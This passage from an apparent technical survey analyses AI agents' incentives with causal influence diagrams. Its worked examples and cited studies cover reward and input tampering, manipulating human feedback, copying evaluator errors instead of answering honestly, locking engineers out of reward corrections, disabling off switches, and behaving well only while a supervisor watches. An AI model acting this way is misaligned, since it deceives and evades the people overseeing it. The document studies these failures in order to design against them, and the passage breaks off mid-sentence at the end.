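A robot that covers a shared camera also blinds itself, and how much this deters it depends on what it needs to see. In another invented example, a reward function scores two images from a warehouse robot's camera. A real first image scores 0.6 on average, while a picture of a tidy shelf taped over the lens scores 1. The robot must then choose between the right bin, which scores 1, and the wrong bin, which scores 0. The real first image would have shown it which bin is right.

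| | Honest image | Taped picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shared camera, picture falls off before the second score | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Separate camera for the robot, picture falls off | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Shared camera, picture stays on | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the robot has to guess the bin, and it loses more reward by guessing than it gains from the picture. With its own camera, it can fool the reward function and still pick the right bin. In the last row, it cannot see the bins but no longer needs to, because the reward function scores the picture both times. A shared observation therefore discourages input tampering only if the fake hides something the agent needs for reward the fake does not provide. It does not discourage the agent in the input tampering gridworld, where the fake diamonds stay in view and the agent can reach the goal area without seeing the real tiles.

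### Changing what a person thinks

In the content recommendation example from *Agent Incentives*, where a system earns reward for clicks on the posts it chooses, the path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

passes the test, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may click more predictably, which would reward the system for posts that stir up strong emotions.

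The user's original opinions and the system's model of them have possible value of control, since different opinions might bring more clicks. Neither is downstream of the choice of posts, so neither passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. An analyst using value of control would have to examine four variables, while the stricter test leaves only the influenced opinions and the clicks.

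The redesign that rewards predicted clicks takes away this incentive, but people still read the posts, which may go on changing their opinions.

*Counterfactual control incentives* applies the same analysis to an online game that matches players with opponents and earns money by selling items. The system picks an opponent for a new player, who loses, concludes that winning depends on an expensive item, and buys it. The path runs from the choice of opponent, through the player's beliefs after the match, to the money spent.

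### Misleading the people who train other agents

An agent may gain by influencing another agent's evaluator as well as its own. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) consider assistants that each learn what to do from their own human. One assistant can change another's behaviour by changing what that assistant's human tells it.

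*Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) gives two graphical conditions for an incentive to influence the evaluator. The first is a path from the manipulating agent's decision, through the other human's feedback and the other agent's decision, to the manipulator's reward. The second is a path from the manipulator's decision to the other team's reward. An agent that helps the other human by correcting a mistake would also meet these conditions. An informal summary under the same title (Ward, 2022) narrows the definition to influence that leaves the target worse off, but the graph's arrows alone cannot show whether the target is worse off.

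Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game about vaccines. Two teams each consist of a human and an assistant. A team's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly its human favours type one. Each human states a preferred type, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. If its own human cares only about type one, 90 vaccines of type two are worth nothing to its team, so it stands to gain if the other assistant never learns that its human wants them. The threatened human's best response is to give in and withhold honest feedback.

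As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose the shared value prior, a built-in assumption that all the humans want similar things. In the game, the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 vaccines of type one beats making 50 of each only if 90θ > 50, so θ must exceed 5/9, which is 1/18 above one half. If the two humans prefer different types, their values of θ lie on either side of one half, so a gap of less than 1/18 means that 50 of each is better for both teams. The manipulating assistant needs the other human's honest answer to find out whether the two humans' preferences differ, so it gets a better result by listening than by threatening.

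Ward and colleagues warn that the assumption may be false, and that even if it is true, influence may be worth more than information. An assistant that values information might also interrogate the other human. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's summary, objected that the remedy is temporary at best, since the assistant will start manipulating once it has learned what it can about its reward. Ward largely agreed and suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences that change over time. The objection looks decisive for any assistant that ends up nearly certain of its reward, because honest answers are then worth almost nothing to it.

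A theorem in Ward's summary also shows that a person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences if a manipulator can make them behave in any way it likes and chooses that behaviour independently of what they want. Few manipulators have that much power, so less information will usually be lost. But some is lost even when no manipulation has occurred, if the learner cannot tell whether it has.

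Influencing a single evaluator could be enough to change the trained policy substantially. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which several people supply the feedback and may misreport it to get the behaviour they prefer. It shows that with existing algorithms, one such person can push the trained policy arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. It also shows that, in the worst case, any algorithm that removes the reason to misreport performs k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. The people in this study misreport for their own ends, but an agent that could dictate one person's feedback could shift the policy just as far.

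### Checking a diagram with software

Searching for paths by hand is tedious in a diagram with forty nodes. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library that does it automatically. The user enters the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. For a diagram with one decision, the library can then list or colour every variable that admits an instrumental control incentive. It runs the graphical tests for value of control, value of information and response incentives in the same way. On the content recommendation diagram, it returns the influenced opinions, the clicks and the posts themselves, since the decision counts as part of its own path.

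If the user also supplies probabilities, PyCID can find an optimal policy and calculate expected utility, with or without an intervention. In the flattery example, it can show that flattery is optimal, with an expected utility of 0.85, and that this falls to 0.60 if the user sets the mood to neutral while keeping the flattering policy. Setting the mood directly works here because the answer completely determines it. If the mood also varied by chance, the user would have to work out what it would have been after a plain answer in the same circumstances.

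Fox and colleagues left the numerical version of the instrumental control incentive for future work, along with incentive tests for diagrams with several decisions or agents. The package page for *PyCID* 0.8, from the Causal Incentives project, likewise lists graphical tests for incentives. An analyst can apply these tests to a tampering diagram with several time steps, or to the vaccine game, by fixing the policies for all decisions except the one being tested and entering those other decisions as chance nodes. The result then holds only for the fixed policies.

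## Testing for an incentive to copy the evaluator

An agent that cannot influence its evaluator may still gain by predicting it, as the code-labelling agent does when it calls faulty code correct. The test for an instrumental control incentive does not detect this, because it covers only variables that the agent's decision affects. *Agent Incentives* has two further tests, one for what the agent would gain by knowing a variable and one for whether its decision depends on that variable.

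### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by knowing X before it makes decision D. To test this, the analyst adds an information link X → D to the diagram and compares the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with and without that link. X cannot be downstream of D, because the new link would then create a cycle.

In an expanded version of the code-labelling example, the agent reads the code's logic (L) and comments (C). The logic affects whether the code is correct (Y). The reviewer's verdict (E) depends on Y, on C, and on a habit of the reviewer (H), such as how far the reviewer trusts code with tidy comments. The agent earns a reward (U) of 1 if its answer (D) matches E. The arrows are L → Y → E → U, C → E, H → E and D → U, with information links from L and C to D.

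The graphical test relies on d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph whether one variable could carry information about another, given what is already known. The analyst traces every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known node blocks a path if it sits in a chain (→ B →) or a fork (← B →). A node where two arrows meet (→ B ←) blocks the path unless B or something downstream of it is known. A diagram admits value of information for X if and only if, with the arrow X → D in place, some path from X to a utility node downstream of D stays open given D and the agent's other observations.

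The verdict passes this test through E → U, the reviewer's habit through H → E → U, and the truth through Y → E → U. Under this reward, the truth is useful to the agent only for predicting the verdict. If the agent could read the verdict before answering, E would block the path from Y to U, and the agent would have no use for the truth.

The rule for meeting arrows matters when the agent can see the reviewer's past work. Suppose the agent sees an earlier verdict R, which depended on the reviewer's habit (H) and on whether the earlier code was correct (Y₀). The path Y₀ → R ← H → E → U is open because the agent knows R. Learning that the earlier code was faulty would therefore help the agent, since a reviewer who passed faulty code once is probably lenient.

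An open path shows that X and the utility may be statistically related, but this alone does not mean that knowing X could raise the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that it could by constructing, for any variable that passes the test, a model in which knowing that variable raises the reward.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the agent's decision, D. A response incentive exists on X if every optimal policy responds to X. To test for one, the analyst deletes each information link that fails the value-of-information test and looks for a directed path from X to D. An optimal agent can ignore the deleted links, so if no path remains, at least one optimal policy does not respond to X. If a path remains, some choice of probabilities produces the incentive.

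Designers often want response incentives. The labelling agent should respond to the code's logic, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a system should respond to its shutdown button. An incentive to respond to the comments is more worrying. The link from the comments to D survives the deletion because C → E → U is open, so an optimal labeller may change its answer when only the comments change. If the reward depended on Y instead of E, no open path would lead from the comments to the reward, and the incentive would disappear.

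An analyst can compare which variables admit a response incentive under the actual evaluator with which would if the reward tracked the truth. If a variable admits a response incentive only under the actual evaluator, the agent may be using that variable to copy the evaluator's errors. The comparison is less useful when the variable is also evidence about the truth, for instance if careful programmers write both better code and tidier comments.

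The reviewer's habit has value of information but no response incentive, because no directed path runs from H to D. If the agent can see past verdicts, the graph gains the path H → R → D, and the agent may adjust its answers to each reviewer. However, a policy can fit a reviewer's habit even if the agent never observes evidence of it. If the same reviewer judges every training example, the optimal policy fits that reviewer, and retraining with a different one could produce a different policy. The test does not detect this dependence because it holds the policy fixed.

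A variable can also have a response incentive without value of information. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school they attend, and the school affects their later grades. Every optimal predictor may respond to race through the school, even though knowing an applicant's race would not improve its predictions once it knows the school. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the response incentive on race disappears, but race now has value of information. Similarly, hiding the comments from the labelling agent removes its response incentive on them, but the agent would use any other input that revealed them.

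### Truthful answers, honest answers and copied ones

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the copying problem with a story about a vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and one part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show. The designers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers that people give after watching the video. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

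Friedl and colleagues put this distinction into causal influence diagrams. Their evaluation simulator, the agent that copies the evaluator in the code-labelling example, is a broader version of the human simulator, because the evaluator can be a program as well as a person. They keep the true model of the environment separate from the agent's own model of it, and they define two properties of an answer to a question about Y:

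- An answer is truthful if it equals Y.
- It is honest if it is the value of Y that the agent considers most likely, given what it observes.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate how an honest answer can be false with a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. If he repeats their call when they are wrong, he is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes is also honest, but his error comes from a bad model of the world rather than missing information. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once an agent's observations determine Y and its capability passes some threshold. Under those conditions, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

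### Random errors and learnable errors

The agent earns 1 only if D = E, so the expected reward for an answer d, given observations o, is P(E = d | o). An optimal agent gives the most likely verdict. The chance that the answer is true does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a certain kind of code with tidy comments is correct 30% of the time, so the honest answer for a snippet of this kind is "faulty". One reviewer trusts tidy comments and passes all the correct snippets and five in seven of the faulty ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 80% of the code. Another reviewer ignores the comments but gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, and so passes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

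| Reviewer | Chance of passing the code | Reward for "faulty" (honest) | Reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts tidy comments | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Errs at random, 20% of the time | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With the first reviewer, the agent quadruples its reward by giving the answer it believes to be false. With the second, honesty remains optimal. More generally, if code is correct with probability p and the reviewer errs at random with probability e, then

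P(pass) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, both sides have the same sign as p − ½, so random errors shrink the reward for honesty but never make the other answer better.

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, for some question and some observations in training, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The agent does not have to foresee each mistake. In the example, where 30% of the code is correct, a reviewer who passes all correct code and misses a random 60% of faults would pass 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the code. Nobody can predict which faults this reviewer will miss, but "correct" is still the answer more likely to match the verdict. The paper's informal contrast between systematic mistakes and noisy, unpredictable ones is therefore looser than its definition, under which noise is harmless only if it leaves the most likely verdict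 unchanged.

The reviewer's overall error rate is a poor predictor of whether copying is optimal. If tidy code makes up 2% of the training examples and the first reviewer judges everything else perfectly, this reviewer is wrong only 1% of the time. Copying is still optimal, whereas it was not with a reviewer who was wrong 20% of the time. The average gain from copying is small, though, at 0.012 per example (0.6 on each tidy snippet).

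Whether the agent can learn a mistake also depends on what it sees. Suppose instead that 20% of the snippets have tidy comments, that code of every kind is correct 30% of the time, and that the agent cannot tell the kinds apart. The first reviewer then passes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of the code, so "faulty" is the best answer for every snippet.

### Learnable errors make capable agents dishonest

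Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it adopts an optimal policy under every distributional shift, meaning every change to the probabilities that govern its environment. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

The proof takes a case where the most likely verdict, y_E, differs from the most likely truth, y*. The reward is highest for y_E, so an optimal agent gives that answer. A capable agent has an accurate model of its environment, so it believes that y* is more likely and gives an answer it does not believe. One such case makes the agent dishonest under the definition, even if it answers honestly everywhere else.

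The step about the agent's beliefs relies on an earlier theorem in the same paper, which assumes that Y is guessable. The paper shows that this is equivalent to the agent's observations determining Y with probability 1. The theorem about learnable mistakes does not list this assumption. The example above violates it because tidy code is sometimes correct and sometimes faulty, so the proof as written does not cover the example.

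A weaker assumption seems to be enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent's optimal policies across a large set of shifts reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility. The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose an experimenter tells the agent that a random share q of the first reviewer's verdicts on tidy code will be replaced by "fail". The chance of a pass becomes 0.8(1 − q), which drops below 0.5 when q passes 0.375, so an optimal agent switches from "correct" to "faulty" at that point. The experimenter can calculate the 0.8 from the switching point, so the agent must have been using that figure in some form. The proof extends this method to the other probabilities upstream of the utility.

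In the labelling example, Y affects the utility through the reviewer's verdict. A perfectly capable agent therefore has the right probability for Y, so it can identify the most likely value, if there is only one, without being certain of it. For agents that fall slightly short of optimal, Richens and Everitt show that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the lost utility, as long as the loss is small. An agent that should assign a 70% chance to "faulty" could be off by almost 20 percentage points and still believe that the code is probably faulty. So the first theorem appears to hold without guessability if Y has a single most likely value and affects the verdict.

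Both conditions matter. If the reviewer looks only at the comments, Y has no effect on the reward, and an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about Y. Even if the agent could guess Y from its observations, training would give it no reason to learn how.

The agent must also be capable outside its training distributions. The formal theorem in the paper's appendix assumes only that the agent's policy is optimal on one of the training distributions, which seems too weak. An agent could learn the false belief that tidy code is usually correct and then give exactly the same answers as a simulator, yet it would be honest by the paper's definition.

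Richens and Everitt's result also has exceptions. It holds for "almost all" diagrams, excluding finely tuned ones such as those in which a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average. It requires the best policy to differ under at least some shifts.

### Perfect feedback leaves honesty undetermined

Removing every learnable mistake from the training data makes honesty optimal, but copying the evaluator is still optimal too. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution. If the training method might return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, it may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

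The proof compares a goal that rewards the agent for giving the most likely truth with one that rewards it for matching the evaluator's verdict. The two goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions is therefore optimal in training by either standard, and training gives no basis for rejecting it. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, this agent gives the evaluator's answer. The paper derives this result from a more general lemma about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal the designers did not intend.

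For example, the designers might train the labelling agent only on plain code that the reviewer always judges correctly. An honest agent and a simulator would then both earn full reward, so the designers could not use the training record to distinguish them. When users later submit tidy code of the kind described above, the honest agent answers "faulty" and is right 70% of the time, while the simulator answers "correct" and is right 30% of the time.

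"No mistakes" has a narrow meaning in this proof too. It requires only that the most likely verdict always match the most likely truth. A reviewer who errs at random 20% of the time meets this requirement, so the theorem covers noisy feedback as well as perfect feedback.

Christiano and colleagues had reached the same conclusion informally. They observed that the direct translator and the human simulator behave identically on error-free data, and that it is not obvious which one training would produce. One of their concerns is that the simulator may be simpler. A direct translator has to connect every human concept to the predictor's internal model, a task that may grow as the model becomes more detailed. A simulator needs only a copy of how people reason, which stays the same size regardless of that detail.

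### Does training treat capable agents alike?

The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods have biases, for instance towards simpler or faster solutions, and designers can add others. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, and it would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest agents.

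Finding such a method has proved difficult. Christiano and colleagues consider penalties for complexity, computation time and inconsistent answers, and describe a possible way for a dishonest reporter to do well under each. The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results*, a collection of proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), includes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then vary widely without conveying the predictor's latent knowledge. These counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter could do well under each of these proposals, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

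A preference for honesty would also weaken the implications of the first theorem. The theorem concerns exactly optimal agents, for which even one learnable mistake in a million examples is decisive. Christiano and colleagues argue that if training favoured the honest reporter on perfect data, it would still do so with few enough errors. To keep errors that few, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, training a second system to point out how the person might be wrong, or rechecking the few examples that most strongly favour the simulator. In the labelling example, a preference worth more than 0.012 in average reward would keep the agent honest. It is unknown how large such a preference could be in practice.

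The theorems also assume that feedback depends only on variables the developers can observe, which include the agent's answers but not its beliefs, so they don't cover feedback based on a model's internal workings. The paper further assumes, for simplicity, that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

### Copying without influence

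The first theorem assumes that the agent's answer does not affect the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues take this assumption from Richens and Everitt, whose result excludes tasks in which the decision affects the utility through the environment. One such task is labelling code with an explanation that the reviewer reads. Friedl and colleagues note that later work has partly extended the result to these tasks. The second theorem does not need the assumption, because its proof requires only that an agent with the wrong goal could exist.

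Copying and influence therefore have different causes. An instrumental control incentive on the verdict requires a directed path D ⇢ E ⇢ U. Copying requires only that the agent's observations carry information about E, which they usually do because the agent and the evaluator see the same code. Locking the reviewer's files, running the reviewer on a separate machine, or collecting every verdict before training starts would each remove a path from the agent to the evaluator, but none would make the verdicts harder to predict. Even in ordinary supervised learning, where the labels are fixed in advance, a system scores highest by reproducing the labelling errors it can predict.

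A system that copies the evaluator can also restore another system's incentive to tamper. In the vault example, the designers want the reporter's answers so that they can reject plans that fool the camera. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator would approve any plan whose tampering a person could not detect. The planning system would then have the same incentive to tamper with the camera as it had without the reporter.

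### An evaluator who chooses between two systems

The results so far concern an evaluator who rewards agreement with its own verdict. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, instead study a judge who decides which of two speakers is better informed. They find that truthful reporting can be optimal in this setting. Their main application is training chatbots on human comparisons of two answers.

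The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the answer, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Each speaker wants the judge to choose them, and the judge wants to choose the expert. The judge has a rough estimate of the answer, which is off by at most ε̄. A true report is therefore always within ε̄ of the estimate, so the judge can rule out any report further away.

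If only one report is plausible, the judge knows who the expert is. If both are plausible and the judge picks at random, the quack does best with moderate reports, which are more likely to be plausible. With ε̄ = 0.5, a report of 0 from the quack is plausible half the time and a report of 1 only a quarter of the time, so the quack would win with probability 0.25 by reporting 0 and 0.125 by reporting 1. This is a form of copying, since the quack is guessing what the judge will find believable.

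The judge can remove the quack's advantage from moderate reports by favouring the more extreme report when both are plausible. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic construct, a plausible report of 1 from the quack wins about 83% of the time and a plausible report of 0 about 42% of the time. Overall, the quack wins about 21% of the time with either report. The expert then does best by telling the truth, because a false report gains nothing on average and may be implausible. The judge picks the expert about 79% of the time, and no other rules for questioning the speakers could do better.

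This does not contradict the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues. Their evaluator rewards an answer that matches its own best guess, so a better-informed agent that knows the guess is wrong loses reward by answering correctly. The judge here uses a rough idea of the answer only to exclude reports, and can reward a surprising one. The speakers' reports also affect the judge's choice, a case the first theorem excludes. The comparison suggests that copying results from how an evaluator with limited knowledge gives rewards, and that limited knowledge alone does not make copying unavoidable.

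The result assumes that exactly one speaker is the expert and that both speakers know which one, conditions that ordinary training may not meet. Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to an imperfectly informed expert, but only if the other speaker's information is a degraded version of the expert's. Their argument does not cover two speakers with independent evidence. Many preference datasets compare two answers from the same model, which fits the set-up poorly.

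The judge also has to understand how its own information can mislead it. A reviewer who doesn't realise they trust tidy comments too much would rule out true answers. The judge must also favour extreme reports by the right amount, even though, when both reports are plausible, the two are equally likely to be correct. Raters may well favour the less extreme report instead, since Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that answers matching the user's beliefs do better in human preference data.

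The game has other equilibria, including one in which neither speaker's report is informative and the judge chooses at random. If the judge initially trusts one speaker more, that speaker avoids extreme reports when uninformed. For example, with ε̄ = 0.5 and initial odds of 60 to 40 in that speaker's favour, the speaker's uninformed reports stay between −2/3 and 2/3.

The second theorem's problem would remain even if the judge applied the right rule throughout training. Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people with fixed goals reveal what they know. An auction can make honest bidding worthwhile because the winner receives the object. A deployed model often receives no reward for its answers, so its honesty depends on the goal it acquired in training. An informed system trained by this judge might have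 learned either to tell the truth or to win the comparison, since both goals lead to the same reports under this judge. The two goals lead to different reports when the evaluator prefers answers that match its own opinion.

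## Choosing an objective that leaves the reward function alone

A standard agent can gain by changing its reward function, through the path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂. Designers can try to cut this path by isolating or encrypting the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. Their reward tampering paper instead changes the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by rewriting the reward function, even if it has access to it. They describe two families of design. In one, the agent scores future states with the current reward function. In the other, it learns a reward function through a process it cannot steer.

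### Scoring the future with today's function

At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θᴿₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θᴿₘ),

where m is the last step of the episode. Each state gets its score from whichever function is running at that step. Current-reward-function optimisation uses today's function, Θᴿₖ, for the whole sum:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θᴿₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θᴿₖ).

To choose an action, the agent simulates the states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function, Θᴿₖ. Rewriting the function for later steps does not directly change these scores, and the agent cannot alter Θᴿₖ because it was set before the agent acted. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluated changes to its utility function on the same principle.

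*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. A bug lets it enter a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. If the agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, this command is optimal, because it guarantees the maximum total (10, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step) however badly the agent then plays. If the agent scores the future with its present function and foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win, the command lowers its expected score. Using the present function protects only the function itself, so the same agent might still change the chessboard program to report wins, which is input tampering.

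An agent that uses the current reward function pursues Θᴿₖ at step k and Θᴿₖ₊₁ at the next step, so a change in the function also changes the plan it prefers. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent (TI). Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it accounts for this inconsistency when it plans, and TI-ignoring if it does not.

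### Planning for the change or ignoring it

In an invented example, a coding agent has three days of work left. Its scoring script gives 10 points for a day of fast work, 6 for a day of careful work and 0 for an idle day. After the first day, an engineer will install a script that gives careful work 10 points and fast work fewer than 10. The agent can use part of the first day to lock the current script or to replace it with one that always returns 100. Either action loses the agent 2 points. The replacement script would give the agent no reason to work, so the example assumes it would then sit idle. The table shows the three-day total that each kind of agent expects.

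| First-day choice | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the script alone | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Lock the script | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 |
| Make it always return 100 | 8 + 100 + 100 = 208 | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 |

The standard agent installs the script that always returns 100. The TI-considering agent locks the engineer out, because today's script gives only 6 points for the careful work it would otherwise do. The TI-ignoring agent leaves the script alone, because it plans as if it would keep doing fast work even if the script changed. That forecast is wrong, and it will score 22 instead of 30 under today's script.

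In the diagram, the TI-considering agent's incentive runs along the path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The second action belongs in effect to another agent with its own objective, and the first agent can align that objective with its own by preserving the reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. In the self-modification paper, Everitt and colleagues extend this result to agents that break ties arbitrarily, showing that any modification such an agent makes is harmless by the standard of its original utility function.

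If that standard is wrong, the agent resists correction. The self-modification paper lists two related problems. If the agent is supposed to learn its goal through updates to the function, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. If its designers make it try unfamiliar actions, it has reason to switch the exploration off, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

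A TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no path from Θᴿ₂ to the reward, so the agent has no reason to block a correction or to protect the function. The self-modification paper proves that the agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify it, so an optimal agent may follow either one, even if that plan damages its own circuits.

The choice between the two depends on whether accidents are a greater danger than mistakes in the reward function. A TI-considering agent might suit a Mars rover that could run into a rock and damage its computer, if the engineers are confident in its reward function. For most systems that people are still correcting, the TI-ignoring agent looks like the better choice. It is also simpler to compute because it doesn't need to predict later reward functions, whereas a TI-considering agent has to start from the last step, work out what it would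 do there under each possible reward function, and reason backwards to the present.

### What must be missing from the diagram

Everitt and colleagues prove these results under three assumptions, each of which removes certain arrows from the diagram.

Both kinds of agent need the assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the task only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function. An agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. For example, if a trading partner signs contracts only with agents whose reward function penalises breaking a contract, adding that penalty could increase reward even as measured by the current function.

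A TI-considering agent also needs an uninformative reward function, meaning one that provides no information about how the task will develop beyond what is already in the state and action. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem by planning as if it will not observe later reward functions.

Finally, both kinds need a state-based reward function, which scores a future state regardless of which reward function is running then. Suppose designers reward the agent for a high score in tomorrow's report, and tomorrow's function calculates that score. The agent then has the same reason as the standard agent to rewrite tomorrow's function, even though today's function evaluates the outcome.

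This last assumption also rules out a penalty for changing the function. The self-modification paper argues that designers do not need one. Some changes are useful, such as those that make the agent compute faster, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only the useful ones.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

The TI-ignoring approach comes from research on interrupting agents. *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its designers consider carrying more important. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so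 they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of the task description.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any process that replaces the action an agent chose with another. They compare four learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates an action's value as

reward + γ × (value of the best next action),

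where γ is the discount factor. It uses the best next action even if a supervisor would prevent it, so the estimate takes no account of interruptions. Sarsa uses a single next action instead of the best one. In "empirical" Sarsa this is the action that the system really carries out, so interruptions lower the value of the states that lead to them. In "virtual" Sarsa it is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which again leaves interruptions out. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they respond to interruptions in any way that pays.

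*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explained the difference by whether an algorithm is on-policy, like Sarsa, or off-policy, like Q-learning. An off-policy algorithm can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it from reaching its goal. In the second, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. In the third, it chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation.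 If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent gets the task it didn't choose.

| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits everywhere | 0.6 |
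| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, exploits only there | 2.7 |

Always completing the real task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw once the supervisor lets it proceed. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

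The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, for the same reason. A designer can avoid this trade-off by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as part of the task. For example, if the training data record the action the agent chose rather than the random one that replaced it, Q-learning treats whisky's effects as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking it.

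The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action and try every combination infinitely often. They do not cover large neural networks. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early example of the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left the analysis of its behaviour to future work.

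Everitt and colleagues infer that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa TI-considering. But choosing Q-learning does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. If each reward comes from the reward function in place at that step, a Q-learning agent in the gridworld can learn to step on the parameter tiles. To remove the incentive, the designers must also score the agent's experience with the current reward function.

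### Reward functions that the agent cannot steer

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't prepare for them. Even if it could predict that the user will ask for diamonds tomorrow, it would still push rocks today, perhaps into places where it can't get them out. An agent that learns its reward function can plan for what it might learn, but it may also gain by influencing what it learns.

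Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the full history h of actions and observations. They call the process uninfluenceable if some other rule assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment μ alone, such that

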